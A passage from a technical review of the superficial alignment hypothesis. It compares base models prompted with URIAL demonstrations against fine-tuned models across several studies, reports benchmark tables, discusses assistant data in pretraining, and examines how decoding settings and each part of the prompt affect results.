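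They tried a range of prompts. The simplest was URIAL with its human-written answers. Replacing those with answers from the fine-tuned model brought the base model closer to the target, and choosing example questions similar to the new one brought it closer still. The best prompts also included, as a hint about content, GPT-4's summary of the fine-tuned model's answer to the same question. With these prompts, similarity reached 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones. GPT-4 also rated how well 30 answers from each set matched in content and format, with 2 as a full match, and the averages were 1.73 and 1.40 respectively.

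Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures the useful part of what the base model can already write, without extending what it can write. Their results support only the narrower claim that the base model can write such an answer when given hints about roughly what the answer should contain. The comparison also slightly favours the base model, because it is scored on the closest of its five answers while the target is an average over pairs. However, an open question has many good answers, and a measure based on shared words penalises a model for giving a different one. The hints may have helped partly by removing that penalty.

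The same study gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning changes only the style of an answer. On the disputed questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and presented both sides much more often. A single answer from the chat model tended to cover the useful points that were spread across several base model samples, and what it left out was mostly unhelpful. The base model could already produce these points, but collecting them in one answer changes its content as well as its format.

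### A few tokens can matter a great deal

Another way around the limits of the token-shift test is to let the base model write and intervene only occasionally. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) first repeated the test on larger models and found that the base model is usually unsure at shifted positions. Its top choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the shifted ones. So they let a large base model write until its confidence dropped below a threshold, had a small fine-tuned model supply the next word, and then let the base model continue.

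The small model supplied roughly a tenth of the tokens. Llama-2-70B alone averaged 33.8 on eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 42.5. Together they averaged 57.9, slightly above the 56.7 of Llama-2-70B-chat. The most striking result was on puzzles that ask for the last letters of several words joined together. Google's base model Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of them and the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved 4.7%, but the pair solved 86%.

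This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the token-shift test, because here the large base model mostly has to continue from its own words. It evidently could solve the puzzles but lacked a way to approach them. But some of the small model's words affected more than tone. In one example, the small model supplied "So, let's", and the base model then worked through an arithmetic problem step by step and got it right. Without help, the base model had immediately given a wrong answer.

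*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows how much can depend on such words. The team studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The base model Qwen2.5-32B solved about 8% of a set of competition maths problems, and a version trained this way solved about 25%. The team then had the base model write answers, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' predictions clearly differed. Replacing 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised the base model's score above 25%. In the opposite experiment, substituting 29 of the base model's tokens per answer lowered the trained model's score to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

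The Qwen team found that under 4% of tokens accounted for a threefold difference in accuracy. Lin and colleagues argued that alignment is superficial partly because it changes so few tokens, but this result shows that a small number of tokens can have a large effect. The result does fit the claim that the ability comes from pretraining. Even where the base and trained models clearly disagreed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. The team also found that supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so not all training changes so few predictions.

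### What the demonstrations do inside the network

If a few words decide so much, demonstrations may work mainly by getting those words right. In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined this in Llama-2-7B. They took 100 questions with finished answers and measured how much putting demonstrations first changed the model's predictions at each token. As a control, they compared the predictions under two different sets of demonstrations.

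The demonstrations had a large effect at the separator, the few tokens between the question and the answer, and on the first words of the answer, but little effect later in the answer. Replacing one set of demonstrations with another changed little in either of the first two places, so the effect there seems to come from seeing questions answered, whatever the topic. This fits the idea that the model recognises a familiar task rather than learning a new one, which Brown and colleagues had left open.

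At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hidden states at the separator hold a compact version of the task, roughly "answer in this way", which the model uses to begin its answer. They tested this with progressive in-context alignment. The model writes the first ten tokens of its answer with the demonstrations in the prompt. The program then deletes the demonstrations and puts the saved hidden states back at the separator in the earlier layers, and the model finishes the answer. The table gives the win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as judge, for the full method and for each half of it alone.

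| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 24.7% | 33.7% | 43.3% |
| Demonstrations throughout | 42.5% | 59.8% | 62.0% |
| Saved hidden states only | 36.5% | 53.6% | 61.2% |
| Demonstrations for ten tokens only | 42.1% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Both | 45.9% | 62.8% | 66.4% |

Keeping the demonstrations in the prompt for only the first ten tokens of a response gives almost the whole benefit of keeping them throughout. Using only the saved hidden states, with no demonstration text, gives between two thirds and nearly all of that benefit. Liu and colleagues intervened in the model, so these results are stronger evidence than the measurements that suggested the effect. A few tokens are probably enough because, once a page contains "Sure, here are five ways to", a base model can write the list without further instruction.

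The full method's lead over ordinary prompting is less certain, because Liu and colleagues used the same benchmark to decide how many layers to restore. The demonstrations also have some influence on the later parts of an answer. When Llama-2-13B had demonstrations for only ten tokens, its score for depth on just-eval-instruct fell from 4.37 to 3.60. The method did badly on requests for lists, such as one for famous musicians. In a list, the demonstrations affected the first words of each new item more than the rest, as they did at the start of an answer.

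In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that words after the opening matter. They trained a second model, called a value model, to predict how good an unfinished answer will be once it is complete. At selected positions, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each leading candidate by e^(βV), where V is the predicted value and β sets the strength of the steering. With β at 1, if one candidate's value is 2 points higher than another's, its probability is multiplied by about 7.4 times as much.

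Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well for safety but soon stopped helping on ordinary requests. Steering wherever the base model was most uncertain worked best on both. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models matched their fine-tuned versions on most benchmarks when 20% to 40% of tokens were steered, and steering every token was often worse. Meta's Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but remained behind on helpfulness and honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to the base models' weaker fluency.

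This supports the view that a good base model needs guidance only at certain points. It supports less strongly the idea that the guidance is simple, because the value model was usually as large as the model it steered, and Hu and colleagues trained it on scores from a reward model. They didn't change the base model's weights, but the value model had learned much of what preference tuning would have taught the base model.

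### Is it only style?

The superficial alignment hypothesis claims that abilities come from pretraining and that tuning adds mostly format and style. The second claim has held up less well. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze everything in Llama-2 except the last step, which turns the final hidden state into scores for each possible next token, and trained that step to imitate Llama-2-chat. This training can change which tokens score highest, but not how the model processes the preceding text.

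This was enough to reproduce all of the chat model's gains on tests of toxic and harmful output, 78% of its gains in truthfulness, and 58% of its gains on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. URIAL did less well on maths, raising Llama-2-7B's score from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model, and Llama-2-13B's from 6.6% to 17.7%, compared with 32.4%.

One maths problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The unchanged base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With its last step retrained, the model began "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and correctly worked out the cost of each kind as $204, $160 and $330. Its new way of answering had led it to a sensible method, but it then added the costs up to $894 instead of $694, a mistake the chat model avoided.

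Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found a similar split. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on maths problems, about 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while its reasoning kept improving with more data. They also compared two versions of the model, one trained on 1,000 of LIMA's examples and the other on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked to choose between their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis, including URIAL's scores, comes from judges of this kind.

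Later work on reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. In experiments with a small base model, OLMo-2-1B, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a minimal amount of supervised training on form alone taught the form, and that reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. None of this proves that training creates new abilities, because the base model might already have been able to reason better but rarely did so, as in the Qwen team's experiments. Still, tripling a maths score seems like more than a change of style.

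### A precise version of the hypothesis

Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording, since Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a measure of information. They define the complexity of a task T, at a performance level δ and given a model with weights θ, as

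C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program that can use the model, and its length in bits includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the required score. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

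Earlier researchers treated prompts, small training sets and compact weight changes as separate arguments for the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all three as ways of writing a short program. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so they searched for the shortest they could find. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. No base model in the study scored above 30% on that test without help. Prompts, including URIAL's format, gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples among medium-length ones, and stored weight changes among the longest.

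The definition also addresses some criticisms. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, but the new hypothesis only concerns reaching a stated level of performance, δ. The last few points of performance may need far more information than the first fifty. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject Chen and colleagues' measure, because retraining the last step takes a long program and gives poor accuracy. They see no reason to count only that kind of change as superficial.

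Their results for instruction following are less encouraging for a short prompt. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, they needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to get their best score from the base model Olmo3-7B. The URIAL prompt is about 4 kilobytes of plain text. With the fully trained version of Olmo3-7B, programs longer than about a kilobyte improved the score little further. By this measure, training stores in the weights most of what a program would otherwise have to supply. The difference between the two models may be partly an artefact, because the developers included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in the later training.

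The new definition is more precise, but it measures only how much information a model needs, not whether that information concerns style. For example, a very short instruction to work step by step can change a model's reasoning as well as its tone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. URIAL's prompt is short partly because Lin and colleagues had learned from the token-shift test which words to include.

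## How close does a prompted base model come to a fine-tuned one?

How close a prompted base model comes to a fine-tuned one depends mostly on the base model and on whether the user asks a follow-up question. On single questions, Llama-2-70B prompted with URIAL does slightly better than Meta's fine-tuned version. With newer base models, URIAL falls well behind fine-tuning, and the gap grows in longer conversations.

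Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, which supplied only 8% of the questions in Lin and colleagues' own test. Most of their URIAL scores come from AI2's published list, so a biased or careless rerun can't explain the low ones. Zhao and colleagues added scores for the developers' fine-tuned models and ran URIAL themselves on two more base models, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B and OpenAI's GPT-4-Base. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4-Base, the unreleased base model of GPT-4.

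| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 1.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 2.34 |
| GPT-4-Base | 6.50 | 8.99 | 2.49 |

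The fine-tuned model scores higher in every row. The difference is smallest for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues used in their original evaluation. They also used Llama-2-7B, and its fine-tuned version led by only 0.14 on their five-point scale. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, the fine-tuned version leads by 1.70, a much larger lead even after adjusting for the wider scale.

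GPT-4 was the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers in the last row. But the difference is almost as large for Llama-3-70B, where GPT-4 was not grading its own answers.

### One question or a conversation

Much of the difference comes from MT-Bench's second turn, the follow-up question.

| Base model | First turn: URIAL / fine-tuned | Second turn: URIAL / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
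| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

Prompted GPT-4-Base scores one point below the fine-tuned model on the first turn and four points below it on the second. In 2023, Han listed longer conversations as an open problem for in-context alignment. Zhao and colleagues suspect that URIAL does badly on follow-ups because its examples are all single exchanges. Unconnected examples do little to show a base model that a question may depend on the previous answer.

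Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 is already fine-tuned and can hold a conversation without help. Adding the URIAL prompt lowered its first-turn MT-Bench score from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48, so the prompt itself accounts for part of the gap between prompted base models and fine-tuned ones. Singla and colleagues had found that URIAL raised the scores of fine-tuned models, but their test rewarded engaging answers, a quality MT-Bench does not grade separately. Using two-turn demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.43.

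This explanation is incomplete. With the same three examples, Llama-2-70B loses one point between the first turn and the second, while Llama-3-70B loses 2.6 and GPT-4-Base 2.9. This is only a guess, but models that are better at following their context may also copy the pattern of single exchanges more faithfully.

### Better base models or better fine-tuning?

Meta's two 70-billion-parameter models are the clearest example of a fine-tuned model overtaking a prompted one. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the fine-tuned model's first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the prompted model's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71.

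Meta's fine-tuned model improved much more than the prompted one in coding, maths and extraction (pulling facts out of a given text). In coding, the fine-tuned model went from 3.75 to 7.85, and the prompted one from 4.15 to 4.35. In maths, the fine-tuned model went from 4.10 to 7.35, and the prompted one from 3.60 to 3.80. Lin and colleagues had warned that these two subjects might still need fine-tuning. But the Llama 3 gap is just as wide in extraction, where the fine-tuned model rose from 7.40 to 9.75 and the prompted one fell from 7.70 to 6.20.

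The Llama-3-70B base model trained on far more text than its predecessor and was almost certainly better at coding and maths. The gap probably grew because Meta's fine-tuning improved a great deal and URIAL failed to bring out much of what the new base model could do. At the smaller size, the prompted model did benefit from the newer base. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B, the first-turn score rose by 1.09 with URIAL and by 1.15 with fine-tuning, so almost all of the widening in the gap at that size came from second turns.

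Among the prompted models, GPT-4-Base has the highest scores in coding, maths and reasoning but the lowest in writing, science and the humanities, where it scores 5.93 and the prompted Llama-2-7B scores 8.08. GPT-4-Base is very unlikely to know less about history than a model with 7 billion parameters, so the prompt didn't reliably get it to use what it knows.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models, and that URIAL's were chosen without the newer models in mind. They added examples selected for Mistral-7B v0.2 to the prompts of other base models, with mixed results. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a well-chosen fourth example raised the first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. URIAL's scores on recent models therefore understate what prompting can do, though even the improved prompts scored below the developers' fine-tuned models.

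### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Comparing URIAL with a developer's finished assistant is a little unfair, because URIAL uses only three examples while the assistant has been through a large training programme. So Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, taken from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote by combining randomly chosen skills. For example, GPT-4-Turbo combined "developing training programs" and "digital proficiency" into a request for help planning a computer course for older people.

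The researchers either placed a random sample of these examples in the prompt, under URIAL's rules, or used a sample of the same size for SFT. About 50 examples fit in the context of Mistral-7B v0.2, and more than 200 fit in that of Llama-3.1-8B. SFT has no such limit, so they also ran it on larger samples, up to the full 4,000 examples. They repeated each experiment with several samples.

| | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
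|---|---|---|
| First turn, few examples | Nearly identical up to 50 | Prompting ahead from 3 to 30 |
| First turn, many examples | SFT keeps improving beyond 50 | SFT needs 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt |
| Second turn | SFT improves with more data, prompting gets worse | SFT ahead throughout |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best prompts had 20 to 30 examples, and SFT needed about a hundred times as many to match them on first turns. SFT also did better than one might expect with very little data. Training for six passes over as few as three examples didn't damage the model, though it easily could have.

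The results reverse in the second turn of a conversation. SkillMix contains only single exchanges, but models fine-tuned on it became better at follow-up questions, and on Mistral-7B they almost matched Mistral AI's own assistant. When the examples were in the prompt instead, each increase in their number made second answers worse, until they were worse than the base model's. The same text thus taught the models a general habit of answering when they trained on it, but a narrower pattern when it was only in the prompt. Askell and colleagues' example of the counted numbers had suggested something similar.

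In a small measurement over 25 SkillMix answers, Zhao and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of plain Mistral-7B with those of prompted and fine-tuned versions. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ. With URIAL, the divergence fell almost to zero after the first few tokens, which agrees with the earlier finding that demonstrations mostly affect how an answer begins. SFT on just three examples changed the predictions throughout the answer, and SFT on 4,000 changed them more. The second-turn results may be partly explained by SFT changing the model's predictions everywhere, including on text that looks nothing like the training examples.

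Prompting and fine-tuning perform nearly equally on the first turn only when the data is good. Both did considerably worse with Evol-Instruct, an older and weaker set of machine-written instructions, and the model scored lower when prompted with three Evol-Instruct examples than with URIAL's three.

The choice between prompting and SFT depends partly on computing resources. SFT takes computing time once, while long demonstrations take up memory and context in every conversation. A developer loses little by prompting if they have twenty good examples and their users ask only one question each. A developer with 4,000 examples has to use SFT, because the examples do not fit in either model's context.

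### Knowledge, tools and exact instructions

Chat scores measure only part of what people want from an assistant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested Llama-2 on four kinds of task. They compared URIAL with the bare base model, Meta's chat model, and two versions they fine-tuned, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on about 56,000 Alpaca examples written by GPT-4. The table gives results for the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

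| Test (7B / 70B) | Bare base model | URIAL | SFT on LIMA | SFT on Alpaca | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 30.7 / 42.2 | 27.5 / 34.3 | 18.2 / 34.0 | 20.3 / 32.0 | 18.6 / 29.4 |
| Tool use | not tested | 28.0 / 46.9 | 8.6 / 17.6 | 21.6 / 42.6 | 31.1 / 41.3 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 2.75 / 4.05 | 4.39 / 6.34 | 4.10 / 5.85 | 5.45 / 6.64 | 6.54 / 6.65 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 1.74 / 2.88 | 2.31 / 4.34 | 2.61 / 3.50 | 2.59 / 3.03 | 4.88 / 5.98 |
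| IFEval | 26.5 / 30.9 | 20.6 / 31.1 | 21.3 / 31.0 | 27.4 / 43.5 | 41.5 / 45.5 |

On factual questions, the bare base model scores highest, URIAL second and the fine-tuned models lowest. Huang and colleagues conclude that any alignment reduces a model's knowledge, and that URIAL reduces it least. One reason to doubt this is that an answer counts as correct only if the right words appear in its first sentence. A model that knows the fact can therefore lose the point by starting with a greeting or a general remark.

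Two of the researchers' own results suggest that this happened often. Adding a system prompt to Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered its score from 18.6 to 10.2, although a system prompt cannot remove facts from the weights. Removing URIAL's headings and fences while keeping its rules and examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter base model's score from 27.5 to 17.8. The models probably still gave at least some of the "lost" knowledge in the second sentence of their answers.

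For tool use, Huang and colleagues tested the models on 100 samples from T-Eval, a benchmark that separately tests planning a task, choosing a tool and reviewing its output. URIAL beat Llama-2-chat at 13 and 70 billion parameters and lost narrowly at 7 billion. This counts in URIAL's favour, since nothing in its prompt concerns tools. With examples written by GPT-4 and different markers, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 57.9. But small changes in format had large effects. On the part of the test about following the required output format, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 75.5 with URIAL's usual markers and 22.0 with the alternative ones. Llama-2-chat is also a weak baseline by current standards, because developers now train assistants specifically to use tools.

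URIAL's worst result is on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the base model followed them less often with the URIAL prompt than without it, and at 70 billion the prompt made no difference. A likely reason is that the model copies the layout of the prompt's three examples even when the user asks for a different one. Meta's smallest chat model scored ten points higher than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. These results fit Vergara-Browne and colleagues' estimate that good IFEval performance takes far more information than the URIAL prompt holds.

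URIAL, which uses three demonstrations, and SFT on LIMA's thousand examples have close scores on MT-Bench and IFEval. At 7 billion parameters the scores are almost the same: URIAL averages 3.35 on MT-Bench and 20.6 on IFEval, and SFT on LIMA averages 3.36 and 21.3. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' result that prompting compares well with SFT on small datasets. However, SFT on LIMA is a modest standard, since SFT on 56,000 examples did better on most of these measures.

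The second-turn scores conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that SFT on single exchanges taught models to handle follow-ups. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, which also consists of single exchanges, it scored 6.64 on the first turn but only 3.03 on the second, below URIAL's 4.34. The conflict could arise because Huang and colleagues used older base models, or because their limited hardware led them to use QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains only a small set of added weights. Until someone repeats the comparison on more models, SFT's advantage in conversation is better supported for developers' full training, where every source finds it, than for training on a small set of single exchanges.

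### Assistant data in recent base models

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that the prompt turns a text predictor into an assistant. That is reasonable only if the base model was not already trained on text written by AI assistants, and recent base models often were.

AI2 gives an unusually full account of its training data in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open Olmo 3 models. After the main pretraining came midtraining, a shorter stage of next-token training on a smaller, better selection of text. AI2 still calls the resulting model the base model. Of the 100 billion tokens in this stage, 1.1 billion came from the SFT data for Tülu 3, an earlier AI2 assistant, and 5 billion from Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. About 8.3 billion more were "thinking traces", in which other models reason through problems step by step. The Tülu portion alone has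 nearly 1,500 times as many tokens as LIMA's training set.

The practice is older than Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining data pool for Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2.

AI2 included this material to prepare the model for later fine-tuning. It also ran a version of the stage without the instructions and thinking traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the model's average on AI2's tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7, and its maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. Running URIAL on both versions would take little compute and would show directly how much such data improves a prompted model. However, AI2 judged how good an assistant each candidate mixture would lead to by fine-tuning the model and testing the result, which is the step URIAL was meant to avoid.

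Assistant data also affects which web pages a model is trained on. To rate pages for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, AI2 trained a classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. AI2 then repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times, so even Olmo 3's ordinary web text leans towards pages that resemble a chatbot's answers.

Other developers publish less, but their models' behaviour provides some evidence. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding prompt. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response answered the question or only continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. Both it and Llama-3.1-8B answered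 more often when the prompt presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

Demonstrations can lower the Qwen models' scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, and 23.8 when four worked examples came first. Alibaba used question-and-answer data from its chat models when pretraining the Qwen2.5-Math series. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that it joined each question directly to its answer, so that a question alone is already the prompt that best matches the pretraining data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that base models from the next generation, Qwen3, could break a task into numbered steps and keep to a persona, while Llama-3 base models tended to loop or repeat the prompt.

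*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when a question is in the chat format of its fine-tuned version. That format uses special tokens to mark where each speaker begins and ends, and the base model evidently cannot process them. But this is little evidence about whether its training data included assistants' answers. AI2 tested such tokens in midtraining and found that the base model then wrote them into its own output, which reduced its score on the GSM8K maths problems from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. So AI2 removed the tokens and kept the conversations, with blank lines between the messages. That data includes over a million assistant answers, but a model trained on it would still not have learned what the special tokens mean.

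Even developers who don't add chatbot text to their training data collect some from the web, where it has been common since 2023. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says that nobody can rule out training on such text for recent base models like Llama and Mistral. The paper includes OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean case and compares it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests and so is free of their fallout.

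This matters little to a developer who only wants a working assistant, but it weakens Lin and colleagues' argument from URIAL's success that ordinary pretraining already provides almost everything an assistant needs. Llama-2 is a fairly good test of that claim because Meta trained it before chatbot text had spread widely. Olmo 3 is a poor test because its training data already included more than a million demonstrations, and three more in the prompt may only bring out what it learned from those. The short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for Olmo 3 are weak evidence for the claim for the same reason.

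Assistant data does not guarantee a good score with URIAL either. The Llama 3 models are newer than Llama 2, so their training data could include more chatbot text, yet they are further behind their fine-tuned versions. There seems to be no published comparison like Zhao and colleagues' for the base models of 2025 and 2026. A useful one would test each model with and without the URIAL prompt, because the demonstrations add much less if a base model already answers every question without them.

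## Which parts of the prompt do the work?

With the right decoding settings, the URIAL prompt only slightly improves Mistral-7B v0.2's answers to single questions. Zhao and colleagues changed one component at a time and scored the results on MT-Bench's first turns. The base model scored 7.00 with the full prompt and 6.61 without any demonstrations.

They used a later version of URIAL that has no example of a refusal. Its three questions ask what the common types of renewable energy are, how many clips Natalia sold in two months, and how to deep-fry a turkey properly.

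### Decoding settings

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and a program turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly these probabilities favour the highest logit:

P(w) = e^(z_w/τ) / Σ_v e^(z_v/τ)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

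Random sampling harms base models most because they spread their probability over many kinds of document. After a question, an answer may be the most likely continuation, but a second question or a line of forum chatter is also possible. If the program picks one of those, the model continues from there. Suppose tokens that would derail the answer have a total probability of 1% at each step. The chance of generating 200 tokens without picking one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If fine-tuning cuts that 1% to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 82%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it avoids the problem wherever that token is a good one.

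*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models followed instructions best at a moderate temperature.

Greedy decoding also tends to get stuck in loops, since a sentence that has already appeared twice is very likely to appear a third time. The repetition penalty, θ, counters this by lowering the logit of every token the model has already used. Positive logits are divided by θ, and negative ones are multiplied by it. Zhao and colleagues set θ to 1.15 for base models, near the bottom of the usual range of 1.1 to 1.3 given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). At 1.15, a used token with a logit of 10 drops to 8.7, so a new token with a logit of 9 ranks above it.

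The repetition penalty applies to correct repeats as well as loops. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), on a document transcription model, reports that a penalty of 1.1 reduced looping but could also discourage correct repeats, such as the same digit in several cells of a table. Code and arithmetic also contain many repeats, so the setting that helps a base model chat may make it worse at those tasks.

The apparent size of URIAL's effect depends heavily on the baseline. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported a score of 2.93 for the same base model without demonstrations. They added the decoding experiments in October. URIAL adds about four points to the 2.93 baseline but only 0.39 to the 6.61 baseline. Over the test's 80 first-turn answers, 0.39 amounts to about 31 points in total, which a few failed answers could account for.

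I would not go on to conclude that demonstrations are useless, and this is where a second benchmark helps.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and reports how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusted for length. Mistral-7B v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons without demonstrations and 8.2% with URIAL. Without demonstrations, other base models do much worse than Mistral, as Llama-2-7B did in Huang and colleagues' tests.

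### Rules, markers and examples

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the written rules made little difference to the base model. Huang and colleagues found something similar with Llama-2, and their design shows more clearly what each part of the prompt adds. They split the URIAL prompt into its rules, its examples and its markers (the headings and fences), and tested all eight combinations on three model sizes. GPT-4o graded the answers to 200 questions from just-eval-instruct, half of them about safety. The table gives the average score over all six aspects, out of 5.

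| Parts of the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Markers | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Rules | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Rules and markers | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Examples and markers | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Examples and rules | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

Every prompt with examples scores higher than every prompt without them, even when the smallest model gets the examples and the largest does not. The rules and markers matter a good deal without examples, but together they change the average score by no more than 0.15 when examples are included, presumably because the examples already show where an answer starts and what it should look like. Oddly, the 70B model's answers averaged eight words when its prompt contained only the rules.

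The rules did make the two smaller models safer and slightly less helpful. An average over both kinds of question hides that exchange.

Examples seem to help far more here than they did for Mistral on MT-Bench, partly because just-eval-instruct gives more weight to the qualities that URIAL's examples display. When the 70B model already had the rules and markers, adding the examples raised engagement by 1.71 points and depth by 1.67, but clarity by only 0.38. The average answer grew from 94 words to 175. Helpfulness also rose, by 1.13 points, so the improvement wasn't only in style.

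### Does an answer have to fit its question?

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that wrong labels in the demonstrations barely reduced models' performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A prompt of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" at random still shows the model that the input is a review and the output is one of those two words. The model can already judge a review, so it needs little else from the prompt. Lin and colleagues cited this finding to support their view that a demonstration's style matters more than its truth.

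Zhao and colleagues tried the same thing with instructions. They removed the questions, removed the answers, or paired each question with the wrong answer. In one version of the wrong pairing, they shifted every answer by one place, so a maths problem might be followed by instructions for frying a turkey. In two others, they replaced each answer with a random one, either from the same kind of task (one coding answer for another) or from a different kind. The six-example prompt adds three examples they had selected for this model. Its scores come from the first version of the paper.

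| Demonstrations in the prompt | Base model, three examples | Base model, six examples | Fine-tuned model, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 7.68 | 7.58 |
| Answers alone | 6.94 | – | 7.53 |
| Random answers, same kind of task | 6.24 | 5.35 | 6.62 |
| Questions alone | 5.90 | 5.97 | 4.29 |
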